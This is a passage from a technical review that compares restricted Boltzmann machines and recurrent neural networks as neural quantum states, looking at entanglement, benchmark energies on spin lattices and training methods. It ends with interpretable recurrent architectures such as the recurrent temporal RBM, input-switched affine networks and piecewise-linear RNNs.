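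High entanglement doesn't always make a state hard to represent. The matched pairs, for example, are maximally entangled but very simple. A network that can represent some volume-law states may also fail on others. Lange and colleagues give the ground state of the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev model, a model of strongly interacting particles, as a volume-law state that neural networks cannot represent efficiently.

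### Correlations over long distances

*When can classical neural networks represent quantum states?* (Yang, Soleimanifar and colleagues, 2024) proposes conditional correlations as a different guide to difficulty. These measure how strongly distant spins are related when the spins between them are fixed. In the three-spin chain, fixing spin 2 removes the correlation between spins 1 and 3. By contrast, in an even-parity distribution of more than two spins, any two spins appear independent, but each determines the other once all the rest are fixed.

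Yang and colleagues proved that a small RNN can represent the magnitudes of a state's coefficients if conditional correlations fall exponentially with distance. For a chain of n spins, the size of the hidden state only has to grow in proportion to log n. The result does not cover the phases. A state whose coefficients all have the same magnitude has no conditional correlations, but random phases can make it highly entangled. The RNN then has almost nothing to learn about the probabilities, but the phases may be extremely difficult to learn. If all the coefficients are positive, the condition also implies an area law for entanglement, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem therefore guarantees small RNNs mainly for positive states that are not very entangled.

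Long-range conditional correlations don't necessarily make a state hard to represent. When physicists measure the cluster state along certain axes, the conditional correlations extend across the whole chain. The state is still an MPS with a bond dimension of 2, so a suitable RNN can represent it exactly with two complex numbers in its hidden state. But when Yang and colleagues trained RNNs and RBMs to find the ground state for 64 qubits, both generally became less accurate as the axes approached those that produce these long-range correlations. Pan and Clark's exact RBM uses different axes, along which all the coefficients have the same size, so it doesn't show that the harder version is easy for RBMs.

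Ordinary correlations can also be a problem for single-layer RNNs, because information from a distant spin can weaken at every update in between. In a simplified linear RNN that keeps 90% of a signal at each update, only 0.003% remains after 99 updates. The dilated RNN in *Geometry-Induced Long-Range Correlations in Recurrent Neural Network Quantum States* has layers whose connections span 1, 2, 4, 8 or more sites. It can cover 99 sites in four jumps of 64, 32, 2 and 1, which leaves 66% of the signal. The number of jumps grows at most logarithmically with distance, so correlations can follow a power law instead of falling exponentially. The mathematical argument applies to a linear network with weak interactions and some restrictions on its weights.

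The paper tests this on an Ising chain of 100 spins at its critical point, where correlations should follow a power law. RNNs with one to three layers failed to reproduce the power law, while those with four or more layers reproduced it with an exponent close to the correct value of 0.25. Each result came from a single starting point. A six-layer dilated RNN also found the difficult version of the 64-spin cluster state, while training was unstable for a single-layer RNN.

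The extra layers may have helped more with training than with expressive power. A suitable single-layer RNN can represent the cluster state exactly. In the Ising chain, a sum of exponentials with different decay rates can approximate a power law over a limited distance. The shallow networks' failure on 100 spins is therefore weak evidence that they could not represent the state.

Pan and Clark present numerical evidence that RBMs can approximate the ground states of many spin chains efficiently, including some at critical points. The number of hidden units seems to grow at most polynomially with the length of the chain and the required accuracy. This scaling is a conjecture based on examples, so it doesn't prove that RBMs have an advantage over RNNs on such chains.

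### The cost of being autoregressive

An autoregressive network must produce probabilities that sum to 1 at every step. *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* cites evidence that these networks can lack expressive power for some systems of electrons and strongly interacting spins, but adds that careful design has often overcome these problems.

The paper's experiments suggest that one apparent limit of standard RNNs comes from the softmax function. When the random weights were large, the RNNs' entanglement almost disappeared, which does not happen in random RBMs. Softmax turns a large difference between two outputs into near-certainty, so a single configuration received almost all the probability. The researchers replaced softmax with a function that squares each output and divides by the sum of the squares. The network was still autoregressive, but its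 entropy stayed at about 40% of the maximum when the weights were large. Without any normalisation, it reached about 50%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect normalisation to reduce expressive power. If a small RNN represented the same distribution as an RBM, a researcher could calculate the RBM's partition function Z by taking any possible string and dividing its unnormalised probability under the RBM by its probability under the RNN. Martens and colleagues point out that calculating Z is intractable in general. Unless it is much easier than computer scientists think, some RBMs of moderate size have no equivalent RNN of moderate size. This argument applies to the RBMs for which Z is hardest to calculate, and these may not describe any systems that physicists care about.

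The relative sizes of the two networks depend heavily on the distribution:

| Distribution over N variables | Hidden units in the RBM | Numbers in the RNN's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with couplings between neighbours | N − 1 | 1 |
| Even parity | at most N² + 1 | 2, plus any needed to recognise the last position |
| Inner product modulo 2, reading pairs together | exponentially many, with bounded weights | a fixed number |
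| Matching spins in two halves, reading one half first | N/2 | N/2 |
| Hardest RBMs with N hidden units | N | no practical number known |

The RNN is more compact when a short summary of the earlier variables is enough to predict the next one. It is also better when strings vary in length. The RBM is better suited to variables that constrain one another but have no natural order, as long as exact probabilities aren't needed. It also produces high entanglement over a wider range of random weights. Only the deep Boltzmann machine, which has no recurrence, clearly gives up readability for expressive power.

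## Which network performs better on the same task?

Neither network is consistently better. With about the same number of parameters, the RNN did slightly better on one spin model and the RBM did clearly better on another. The results also depend on how researchers impose symmetry, draw samples and adjust the weights, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that a network can represent more.

### How researchers score a ground-state search

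Most direct comparisons come from searches for ground states. Carleo and Troyer began this work in 2017 by using RBMs to approximate the ground states of the Ising model, in which spins interact along one axis, and the Heisenberg model, in which they interact along all three. Hibat-Allah and colleagues did the same with RNNs in 2020.

To estimate the energy of either network, a researcher draws configurations s with probability |ψ(s)|², where ψ(s) is the coefficient, and averages the local energy:

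E_loc(s) = Σ_s′ H_ss′ ψ(s′) / ψ(s)

The entries H_ss′ make up the Hamiltonian, the matrix that defines the energy of the system. Most of them are zero, so the sum usually includes only configurations that differ from s by one or two flipped spins. The formula uses only ratios of coefficients, so the RBM's normalising constant cancels and is much less of a problem here than in tasks that require actual probabilities.

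If ψ is exactly the ground state, the local energy is the same for every configuration, so its variance is zero. Researchers can therefore use the variance to judge the quality of ψ even when they don't know the true energy. This measure is imperfect because the variance is also zero for exact excited states. Where possible, researchers compare the energy with a reliable reference. For chains, this usually comes from the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), a method that optimises matrix product states.

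### Two tests with networks of equal size

In *Optimizing Design Choices for Neural Quantum States*, Reh, Schmitt and Gärttner (2023) compared seven types of network, including an RBM, a simple RNN and two gated RNNs. They gave the networks similar numbers of parameters and trained each until it stopped improving, however much computation that took.

The first test was the transverse-field Ising model on a 12 × 12 lattice. The energy is lower when neighbouring spins match, while a magnetic field pushes each spin towards an equal mixture of up and down. All the coefficients in the ground state are positive. The second test was the J1–J2 model on a 6 × 6 lattice, where J1 is the strength of the interaction between neighbours and J2 is its strength between diagonal neighbours. Both interactions lower the energy when the two spins point in opposite directions, but the four spins of a square cannot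 all be opposite to one another. This conflict, called frustration, gives the coefficients a complicated pattern of signs. Reh and colleagues set J2 to half of J1, where frustration is strongest.

| | 12 × 12 Ising lattice | 6 × 6 J1–J2 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 18 hidden units, 2,592 parameters | 54 hidden units, 3,996 parameters |
| Simple RNN | hidden state of 33 numbers, 2,411 parameters | hidden state of 44 numbers, 4,138 parameters |
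| Reference | lowest energy found by any method, and variance | exact energy |
| Better network | RNN, slightly | RBM, clearly |

On the Ising lattice, the RBM appeared to be among the worst of the seven networks. The RNNs did reasonably well at every field strength and outperformed the other networks in strong fields. Gating made almost no difference. But the gaps between networks were small, and Reh and colleagues concluded that every architecture could approximate this ground state well.

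Hibat-Allah and colleagues had already studied the same model on a lattice of this size. Their two-dimensional RNN, with about 21,000 parameters, matched a one-dimensional RNN with about 152,000 and a convolutional network with about 800,000. Fitting the network to the shape of the lattice therefore meant it needed far fewer parameters.

They compared their RNN with an RBM only by counting parameters, without training the RBM. By their count, an RNN for 1,000 spins is as large as an RBM with eight hidden units, but this assumes that the RBM shares no weights. If the spins form a ring, a researcher can reuse one hidden unit's 1,000 weights at every position to make 1,000 hidden units. Eight such sets of weights give 8,000 hidden units with about 8,000 parameters. As Reh and colleagues point out, an RBM that shares its weights in this way is a one-layer convolutional network. Both networks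 can therefore share weights across sites, although sharing suits an RBM only when the system looks the same from every site.

### Why the RBM won on the frustrated lattice

The J1–J2 lattice looks the same after shifts, rotations and reflections, so configurations that these operations turn into one another should have coefficients of the same size. A trained network will not satisfy this exactly. Researchers can enforce it by averaging over all the equivalent configurations, and Reh and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

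- They averaged the logarithms of the coefficients.
- They averaged the coefficients themselves, so that coefficients with opposite signs partly cancel.
- They averaged the squared sizes and the phases separately.

For the RBM, averaging the coefficients worked best by far. All the networks started with the Marshall sign rule, which sets each coefficient's sign by counting the up spins on every other site, as on the black squares of a chessboard. The rule is only approximately correct for this model, and the RBM learned exceptions to it only when Reh and colleagues averaged the coefficients. With the other two methods, it adjusted the sizes of the coefficients but not their signs.

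An RNN that draws exact samples cannot use the best method, which is to average the coefficients of equivalent configurations. Suppose two equivalent configurations have coefficients of 0.5 and −0.3. The RNN draws one of them with probability 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Averaging the coefficients gives each a value of 0.1, and their squares add up to only 0.02. The RNN would still draw these configurations with probability 0.34, so the samples would come from the wrong distribution. For the RNNs, Reh and colleagues instead averaged the squared sizes, which gives each coefficient a size of 0.41 and preserves the total of 0.34.

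The RBM and the RNNs had about the same number of parameters but used different symmetry methods. To test how much the method mattered, Reh and colleagues trained one RNN with 3,442 parameters both ways. It did much better when they averaged its coefficients and sampled with a Markov chain, even though this meant giving up exact sampling. The RBM's better result is therefore weak evidence that it has more expressive power.

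The symmetry method also affects what researchers can read from the RBM. The conversion from weights to couplings works on the logarithm of the wave function. If researchers average logarithms, the couplings of the symmetrised network are averages of the original ones. Averaging coefficients instead requires the logarithm of a sum of hundreds of terms, which no longer splits into one contribution per hidden unit. This rules out the simple conversion, but researchers could still calculate couplings from ratios of the network's outputs, as with an RNN. On this lattice, the RBM symmetrised by averaging logarithms was easier to interpret but performed considerably worse than the one symmetrised by averaging coefficients.

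Adding physical knowledge can also help. Reh and colleagues listed published energies for a 10 × 10 J1–J2 lattice, where a lower energy is better. Their convolutional network, with 10,952 parameters, reached −0.49586 per spin. The lowest energy in the list, −0.497629, came from an RBM multiplied by a trial state that physicists had designed for such magnets, so we can't tell from this result how well the RBM would have done alone.

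### A benchmark with unequal networks

*Probing Quantum Spin Systems with Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural Network Quantum* (Shamim, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of network on a ring of 100 spins with J1–J2 interactions. It focused mainly on SineKAN, which applies adjustable sine functions along its connections. The other three were an RBM, an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard layered network without recurrence.

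| Network | Parameters | Learning rate | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBM | 1,292,900 | 0.00001 | Markov chain |
| LSTM | 83,240 | 0.001 | exact |
| MLP | 91,905 | 0.001 or 0.0001 | not specified |
| SineKAN | 86,433 | 0.001 or 0.0001 | Markov chain |

A version of SineKAN with built-in reflection symmetry had the lowest energy error for every value of J2 from 0 to 0.6 times J1. Its error was about 0.03% without frustration and 0.04% at J2 = 0.4. The LSTM did best on only one measure, with the lowest variance at J2 = 0.3. SineKAN beat the RBM with one-fifteenth as many parameters.

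The benchmark is a poor guide to whether RBMs or RNNs are better. The RBM had more than 15 times as many parameters as the LSTM, with 128 hidden units for every spin. Shamim and colleagues chose each network's learning rate separately, which is fair in principle, but the RBM's rate was 100 times smaller than the LSTM's. If they trained the RBM with the same algorithm and schedule as SineKAN, no weight could have moved by much more than 0.3 during the run. The RBM may have needed longer training or a different algorithm. Neither the RBM nor the LSTM had the reflection symmetry that helped SineKAN and the MLP.

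Results at J2 = 0.5 also suggest that the set-up matters. Shamim and colleagues report that only SineKAN described this case consistently well. But Hibat-Allah and colleagues had already matched the exact energy, within the error bars, using a gated RNN on 100 spins. Their RNN had three layers of 100 units and started with the Marshall sign rule. They also used an open chain, which has a single ground state made of separate pairs of spins. The ring has two ground states, which may have made the task harder for the LSTM.

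At J2 = 0.6, even the best network had an error of about 1.3%. Shamim and colleagues attribute this to the sign rule they built into the problem, because the rule fails when J2 exceeds 0.5. Their SineKAN had no separate output for phases, so it could do little to correct the signs. The RNN of Hibat-Allah and colleagues had a phase output and could recover some of the signs without the rule, although supplying the rule improved its energies considerably when J2 was small.

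Shamim and colleagues also cite an earlier result from a transformer, a network that can compare every part of its input with every other part. Its error was about 0.0007% without frustration and 0.017% at J2 = 0.4, lower than SineKAN's in both cases. But the transformer used many more samples and a more elaborate training algorithm, so this comparison isn't fair either.

### What exact sampling is worth

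Exact sampling matters because the samples in a Markov chain are not independent. If the correlation between successive values of the local energy is 0.9 and falls geometrically with distance along the chain, 1,024 samples estimate the average energy about as precisely as 54 independent ones. Researchers can compensate by running many chains in parallel or discarding most of the samples, but both take more computing time.

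A chain can also become stuck. Shamim and colleagues saw this with SineKAN on a ring of 20 spins whose ground state involved two opposite arrangements, one starting with an up spin and the other with a down spin. Moving between them requires passing through very unlikely configurations, and the search settled on the wrong energy. To address this, they added a magnetic field that favoured one arrangement, then removed it in 15 steps. Even so, the version without reflection symmetry matched the true state with a score of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, over much of this range.

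An RNN could switch between the two arrangements by drawing a different first spin. But an RNN that has learned only one arrangement will almost never produce the other, and even perfect sampling will not reveal the mistake.

Each RNN evaluation also takes more computation. Suppose that computing the local energy of a configuration of 100 spins requires evaluating the 100 configurations that differ from it by one flip. In an RBM with 100 hidden units, each flip changes the input to every hidden unit by a known amount, so all the flips require about 10,000 additions and as many evaluations of ln cosh. A simple RNN with a hidden state of 50 numbers has to repeat every step after the flipped spin. This averages about 50 steps per flip, with 2,600 multiplications per step, or 13 million multiplications for all the flips. The RNN's steps must also run in order, while a computer can process all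 the RBM's hidden units at once.

The formula for a single RBM coefficient requires one multiplication per weight. With 128 hidden units per spin, doubling the length of the chain quadruples the number of weights, so the formula doesn't support Shamim and colleagues' description of the running time as growing exponentially with length. Reh and colleagues likewise say that the number of RBM parameters grows quadratically when the ratio of hidden to visible units is fixed. They consider neither network ideal for large lattices, because the computation needed to evaluate a symmetrised RNN also grows quadratically.

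Normalisation matters more when researchers learn from data, as in quantum state reconstruction, than when they minimise an energy. They usually want the likelihood of held-out data, which an RNN can calculate exactly but an RBM can only estimate. Unlike an RNN, an RBM trained on data also needs samples from a Markov chain at every update, so it can learn the wrong couplings if the chains are too short, as Decelle and colleagues found.

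### The Heisenberg model on large lattices

The antiferromagnetic Heisenberg model on a square lattice, in which neighbouring spins favour opposite directions, is one of the most common tests of neural quantum states. The Marshall sign rule gives the exact signs for this model, so the networks only have to learn positive coefficients. Moss, Wiersema and colleagues trained a two-dimensional RNN and compared its energies with published ones in *Leveraging recurrence in neural network wavefunctions for large-scale simulations of Heisenberg antiferromagnets* (2025). The values below are energies per spin for lattices that wrap around at the edges, with the uncertainty in the last digit in brackets.

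| Method | 6 × 6 lattice | 10 × 10 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Early RBM | −0.668(5) | not listed |
| RBM with Lanczos steps | −0.678868(2) | −0.671519(4) |
| RNN | −0.67887(2) | −0.67151(2) |
| Convolutional network with improved training | not listed | −0.67155260(3) |
| Quantum Monte Carlo reference | −0.678873(4) | −0.671549(4) |

The early RBM's energy was about 1.6% too high. Later researchers removed nearly all of this error with Lanczos steps, which add states obtained by applying the Hamiltonian to the trained wave function. On the 10 × 10 lattice, the improved RBM's error was about 0.004% and the RNN's was about 0.006%, a difference smaller than the RNN's statistical uncertainty. The convolutional network was closer to the reference than either.

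These energies come from different studies, which did not match the networks' sizes, training time or tuning. The RNN had 791,554 parameters and a hidden state of 256 numbers. The best RBM result also depends on the Lanczos steps, so its weights alone don't describe the final wave function. The table shows that both approaches can be very accurate on small lattices, but not which network is more accurate for a given number of parameters.

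Recurrence has a clearer practical benefit on large lattices. Moss and colleagues first trained their RNN on a 6 × 6 lattice, then used the trained weights as the starting point for the next size, and so on up to 32 × 32. The number of parameters stayed the same. An ordinary RBM with one hidden unit per spin would need 1,296 weights for the smallest lattice and more than a million for the largest, and researchers would have to choose starting values for the new weights at every stage. Other networks that share their weights across sites, such as convolutional ones, could also be enlarged this way.

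Moss and colleagues needed fewer training steps as the lattice grew. They estimate that this cut the running time at least tenfold compared with using the same number of steps for every size. The work still took a lot of computing time, because the time per step should grow with the fourth power of the lattice's width, so doubling the width would make each step about 16 times slower.

The results for all the lattice sizes give an estimated energy of −0.6694886 per spin for an infinite lattice. This differs from the reference value of −0.669437 by less than 0.01%, but the difference is about ten times the combined statistical uncertainty, so the stated error bars leave out some other source of error.

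The correlations were less reliable than the energies. In the true ground state of a finite lattice, correlations should be the same along every axis. In the RNN, correlations along different axes increasingly disagreed as the lattice grew, though longer training delayed the problem. Across all their training runs, Moss and colleagues found that very inaccurate energies came with inaccurate correlations, but once the energy was fairly accurate, improving it further did not reliably improve the correlations. A ranking based on energy could therefore differ from one based on the correlations that physicists want to study.

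### How much depends on the training algorithm

Moss and colleagues trained their RNN with Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts each parameter using recent gradients. Many of the best results for other neural quantum states come from stochastic reconfiguration, which also accounts for how much each parameter change alters the quantum state. Earlier researchers had reported that this method worked poorly on RNNs.

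This affects the fairness of the equal-size tests. Reh and colleagues trained every network with stochastic reconfiguration, which may have put the RNNs at a disadvantage. Training every network with Adam could instead favor the RNNs. A fair comparison might have to train each network with the algorithm that suits it best and give them all the same computing time.

*Quantum Geometric Tensor Preconditioning for Stable Training of Recurrent Neural Quantum States* (2026) gives one reason RNNs are hard to train stably, which is that different parameters can describe the same wave function. In an RNN with a linear update, researchers can replace the numbers in the hidden state with almost any set of independent combinations of them and adjust the weights to match, without changing any probability. This resembles the rotations that make the weights of a linear RBM arbitrary. As a result, the algorithm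 can move the parameters in many directions without changing the wave function.

The other reason is that repeated updates can amplify a small change in a weight. In a simplified linear RNN that preserves a signal from one step to the next, the state's largest sensitivity to its parameters grows at least with the cube of the chain's length. If the network amplifies the signal, this sensitivity grows exponentially. The algorithm therefore has to choose steps when changing the weights in some directions has no effect and changing them in others has a very large one.

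A fairly simple remedy is to add a constant to the matrix that measures these sensitivities, which limits the steps in poorly determined directions. With this change, an RNN with a hidden state of only 32 numbers reached an error several orders of magnitude lower than the same RNN trained with Adam, on an Ising chain of 200 spins at its critical point. Both runs started from the same weights and lasted 500 seconds. The paper also describes extensive tuning for both algorithms, so this is a well-controlled comparison of training methods.

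The improvement was also large for the cluster state, where McNaughton and Hibat-Allah's RNNs had an error of about 1% for 64 spins. With the stabilised algorithm, a standard gated RNN reached an energy of −99.99 ± 0.04 for 100 spins, compared with the exact value of −100. It did not need extra layers or the long connections of a dilated RNN. This is strong evidence that the earlier difficulty came from training, not from a lack of expressive power.

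The new method helped less in two dimensions. It was better than Adam on the Heisenberg lattice but only about equal to it on the frustrated J1–J2 lattice, where the results fluctuated strongly during training. According to the paper, the likely cause is that each site in a two-dimensional RNN receives hidden states from two neighbours, so the number of routes along which a change can spread grows very quickly with the size of the lattice.

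## Can a recurrent network be made readable without losing accuracy?

The RNNs in these comparisons were not designed to be readable, but other researchers have restricted recurrent networks so that their weights or hidden states have a clearer meaning. Some of these restricted networks have matched the accuracy of standard RNNs, mostly on tasks where a standard RNN gains little from being unrestricted. On two harder text tasks, one of the restricted networks was clearly less accurate.

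### An RBM with a memory

Sutskever, Hinton and Taylor, in *The Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, introduced a network in 2008 for sequences such as videos, which have many variables at every step. It uses one RBM per step, all with the same weights, and the hidden units at one step influence those at the next. With units that take the values 0 and 1, the hidden state is

r_t = σ(W v_t + b + U r_(t−1))

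Here v_t is the data at step t, W contains the ordinary RBM weights, and b contains the hidden biases. The logistic function σ turns each total into a number between 0 and 1. This is the update of a simple RNN, but the network's prediction for the next step is a whole RBM with hidden biases b + U r_t, whereas an RNN wave function usually predicts one variable at a time.

The weights in W keep their usual meaning, while those in U describe how hidden units at one step influence hidden units at the next. If U_ij is 3 and hidden unit j was fully active at the last step, the log-odds that unit i is active now rise by 3. With the same input from the data, that could raise unit i's probability of being active from 0.05 to 0.5.

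Researchers can still calculate couplings between variables at the same step, but these now depend on the past. For example, a hidden unit with a bias of −3 and weights of 1 to two variables gives them a coupling of 0.11. If the previous hidden state adds 3 to the bias, the coupling rises to 0.19.

An earlier version of the model passed random hidden values of 0 or 1 from step to step. Inferring those values from the data was very hard, because updating even one of them required the ratio of two partition functions. Sutskever and colleagues instead passed the average values r_t between steps. The data then determine the hidden state completely, as in any RNN, and researchers can train the network much as they would train an RNN.

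The network still has a partition function at every step, so its probabilities cannot be computed exactly, as an RNN's can. Sutskever and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood of held-out data, so they reported prediction errors. On videos of three balls bouncing in a box, the new network's mean squared error per pixel was 0.007, compared with 0.04 for the earlier version. In the videos that the new network generated, the balls kept moving in one direction for longer instead of wandering randomly. On recordings of human movement, the error fell less, from 0.47 to 0.42.

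Sutskever and colleagues compared the network only with its predecessor, so these results don't show how it would do against a standard RNN. They also prevented the hidden units from receiving several earlier frames as direct input. Previous experiments had suggested that with such input, the connections between hidden units add little. Modeling the videos may therefore have required only a short memory.

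Some hidden units in the video network had almost no connections to the pixels but unusually strong connections to other hidden units. These units probably carried information through time. A researcher can't tell what such a unit represents from its weights to the pixels.

### Groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae

In *The recurrent temporal restricted Boltzmann machine captures neural assembly dynamics* (2024), Quiroz Monnens, Peters and colleagues applied the network to brain recordings from eight zebrafish larvae. Each recording covered about 40,000 neurons for about 25 minutes, at roughly four measurements per second.

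The same team had already trained a static RBM on these data. Its weights were sparse, like those of the compositional RBMs for lattice proteins, and sorted the neurons into about 100 to 200 groups whose members tend to fire together. The recurrent version adds a matrix, U, of directed influences between the groups. For 200 groups, U has 40,000 entries, while a matrix of directed influences between individual neurons would have about 1.6 billion.

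Adding recurrence initially made the network less readable. Trained from scratch, the recurrent RBM rarely found compact groups of neurons, because Quiroz Monnens and colleagues could not give it the type of hidden unit that had produced such groups in the static model. They therefore copied W from the static model and let it change only slowly while they trained U.

They judged both models by drawing samples and comparing the samples' statistics with those of held-out data. The table gives the correlations between these two sets of statistics for one fish, and the number of fish for which they reported that the recurrent model did significantly better. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked all the values correctly.

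| Statistic | Static RBM | Recurrent RBM | Fish with a recurrent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activity of each neuron | 0.75 | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Pairs of neurons at the same step | 0.27 | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Pairs of neurons one step apart | 0.27 | 0.56 | 4 of 8 |
| Pairs of hidden units one step apart | 0.88 | 0.92 | 6 of 8 |

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from memory. The recurrent model was much better even at matching the mean activity of each neuron, which a static RBM can do without any information about time and which training pushes it to do. The extra training or the different hidden units may explain part of the improvement. A useful control would continue training the recurrent model with U fixed at zero.

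The comparison of hidden units is even weaker, because the two models had different targets. Each model's samples were scored against hidden values that the same model had inferred from the data. One reviewer, whose comments the journal *eLife* published with the paper, thought this comparison actually showed the recurrent model doing significantly worse.

One reviewer of the paper by Quiroz Monnens and colleagues called the improvement "marginal" and asked what biologists would learn from the connections between groups. The researchers replied that the accuracy figures looked small because the simulated data were sparse and random, but agreed that they had not reached new biological insights. Another reviewer doubted that all the clusters of groups were "spatially localized", as the paper described them. The journal judged the evidence for better performance to be solid.

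Simulated data give better evidence that U can be readable. Quiroz Monnens and colleagues simulated ten groups of 20 neurons with known influences between them. The recurrent RBM recovered the groups and came close to the true influences. An ordinary RBM matched the correlations within each time step about as well, but it added false connections between neurons and groups to account for effects that took place over time. Recurrence made W easier to read and improved predictions here, but the simulation closely matched the model's assumptions.

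One of these assumptions is that all the groups influence one another after the same delay. In another simulation, the delay was four steps, and the researchers kept only every second measurement, then only every third, and so on up to every tenth. The network predicted significantly better than a simple guess based on average activity only when they kept every fourth or every eighth measurement, and it did best with every fourth, which matched the delay.

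The zebrafish recordings measured activity about every 250 milliseconds. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers estimated that groups of neurons interact over about 100 milliseconds, so the recordings may be too slow to capture direct influences. An unrecorded group could also make one group appear to influence another by driving the first immediately and the second a step later. Nobody has yet tested the zebrafish weights by stimulating one group and checking whether the predicted groups respond.

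The restrictions on this network could still have reduced its accuracy. The results suggest that an RBM can gain from recurrence, but neither the 2008 nor the 2024 study included a standard RNN, so we can't tell how much accuracy an RNN would lose by adopting this form.

### A different linear update for each input

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, took the opposite approach and simplified the RNN itself. They note that designing a network for readability typically reduces its performance. Their network has no non-linear function in its update. Instead, it has a separate matrix and bias vector for each possible input:

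h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

In a network that reads text, the letter "q" selects one matrix and the letter "u" another. The readout, R h_t + c, gives a score for each possible next character, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the update is linear once the input is known, the hidden state splits into a sum. After three characters it is

h_3 = W_3 W_2 W_1 h_0 + W_3 W_2 b_1 + W_3 b_2 + b_3

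where W_1 and b_1 are the matrix and bias for the first character, and so on. Multiplying each term by R gives the contribution of one past character to the scores for the next one. These contributions, together with those of c and the starting state h_0, add up exactly to the network's scores. A standard RNN has no such split, because its non-linear function mixes the terms at every step.

After "annual reve", for example, the network predicted "n", as in "revenue". Without the contributions from "annual", it would have predicted "r", as in "reverse". Foerster and colleagues could also interpret some of the parameters directly. The readout bias c reproduced the frequencies of single letters, and adding the contribution of the latest letter's bias reproduced the frequencies of letter pairs.

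The split is exact, but a letter's contribution does not equal the change in scores from replacing that letter. Replacing a letter also changes the matrix that carries all the earlier contributions forward.

Two networks can also give the same predictions but different splits. In the three-spin chain read in the order 1, 2, 3, the log-odds of each spin after the first are 1.33 times the previous spin. One network stores this in its biases, which are 1.33 for up and −1.33 for down, and sets its matrices to zero. The split then credits the previous spin with the whole prediction. Another network has a hidden state of two numbers that starts at (0, 1), has no biases, and multiplies the state by this matrix when it reads a spin x:

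| | From first number | From second number |
|---|---|---|
| To first number | 0 | 1.33 x |
| To second number | 0 | 1 |

The state becomes (1.33 x, 1), and its first number gives the correct log-odds. But under the split, everything comes from the starting state, because there are no biases. The text network's biases evidently held useful information, but the architecture alone doesn't guarantee this.

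Because the update is linear, researchers can also rewrite the hidden state in whichever coordinates are easiest to read. Foerster and colleagues did this for a network with 35 hidden units that counted open brackets of two types, up to a maximum of five. In the new coordinates, an opening bracket moved a marker one place along a row and a closing bracket moved it back. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions had any noticeable effect, and the researchers could explain the whole mechanism.

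### What the linear update costs

The main test of accuracy was predicting the next character in Wikipedia text containing only lowercase letters and spaces. The scores are in bits per character, and lower is better. A score of 1.58 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct characters was about 33%.

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 parameters | 1.28 million parameters |
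|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| RNN with rectified linear units (IRNN) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Input-switched network | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

At the largest size, the readable, input-switched network matched the others, but all five networks scored 1.58 or 1.59, so even the choice between a simple RNN and an LSTM made almost no difference. With fewer parameters, the input-switched network was the worst or tied for the worst.

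Without the switching, a linear RNN scored only 3.1 bits, however large it was, and a non-linear readout improved this to 2.15. Choosing the matrix by input therefore removed a severe restriction. But the task required little memory. When Foerster and colleagues limited the number of past characters that could contribute to a prediction, accuracy improved rapidly as they raised the limit to about ten, then levelled off.

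On harder versions of the task, the readable input-switched network predicted text less accurately than an LSTM. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a larger collection of text with a full range of characters, an input-switched network with 41 million parameters scored 1.36 bits per character, about 24% more than the 1.1 scored by an LSTM with 44 million. Foerster and colleagues tuned these networks by hand because the runs took so long, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

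When the networks read the Wikipedia text in pairs of characters, the LSTM also predicted better, with 3.4 bits per pair compared with 3.55 for the input-switched network. The input-switched network needs a separate matrix for each of the 729 possible pairs. With 1.3 million parameters, its hidden state can hold only about 41 numbers, compared with 216 in the single-character version. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from storing so many matrices rather than from lacking a non-linear function. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, even a hidden state of 100 numbers would require 500 million weights in the matrices alone.

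The separate matrices save computation because the network uses only one of them at each step. Multiplying the matrices for a common word in advance also lets the network process the whole word in a single update.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

A network can also choose its linear update according to its hidden state instead of its input. Researchers use piecewise-linear RNNs of this kind to reconstruct dynamical systems from measurements over time. A common form is

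h_n = A h_(n−1) + W max(0, h_(n−1)) + b

where max(0, h) replaces every negative entry with zero. As long as no entry changes sign, the update is linear. Researchers can therefore find the fixed points exactly by taking each combination of signs, solving a set of linear equations, and checking that the solution has the signs they assumed.

A small network that remembers one of two options shows how this works. It has two hidden units, and each suppresses the other when it is positive:

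h_1 ← 0.5 h_1 − max(0, h_2) + 1

h_2 ← 0.5 h_2 − max(0, h_1) + 1

| Assumed signs of h_1 and h_2 | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative | (2, −2) | stable fixed point, first memory |
| Negative, positive | (−2, 2) | stable fixed point, second memory |
| Both positive | (0.67, 0.67) | saddle between the memories |
| Both negative | (2, 2) | no fixed point, because the signs are wrong |

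The list of fixed points here is complete. Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement of memories and saddles in a much larger RNN, but their search could have missed some fixed points.

Restricting a network to linear pieces need not reduce its accuracy much. The IRNN in the text comparison is piecewise-linear because it uses rectified linear units, and it did about as well as the simple RNN at every size. But the number of sign combinations doubles with each additional unit. A network with 20 units has about a million, which a computer can check, while one with 50 has about a quadrillion. The largest IRNN would have had about 1,100 units, far too many to analyse this way. The main drawback of keeping these networks readable is therefore the limit on their size, which matters more when a task requires more units.

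### RNNs with one to four units

For some tasks, very few units are enough. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained gated RNNs to predict the choices of individual animals and people learning which options brought rewards. In the simplest task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options. One paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point these probabilities switched without warning.

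Psychologists usually describe such behaviour with hand-built models. A reinforcement-learning model stores a value for each option and moves it towards the latest reward. A Bayesian model tracks the probability that each option is currently better. Li and colleagues compared their RNNs with more than 30 models of these types on held-out choices.

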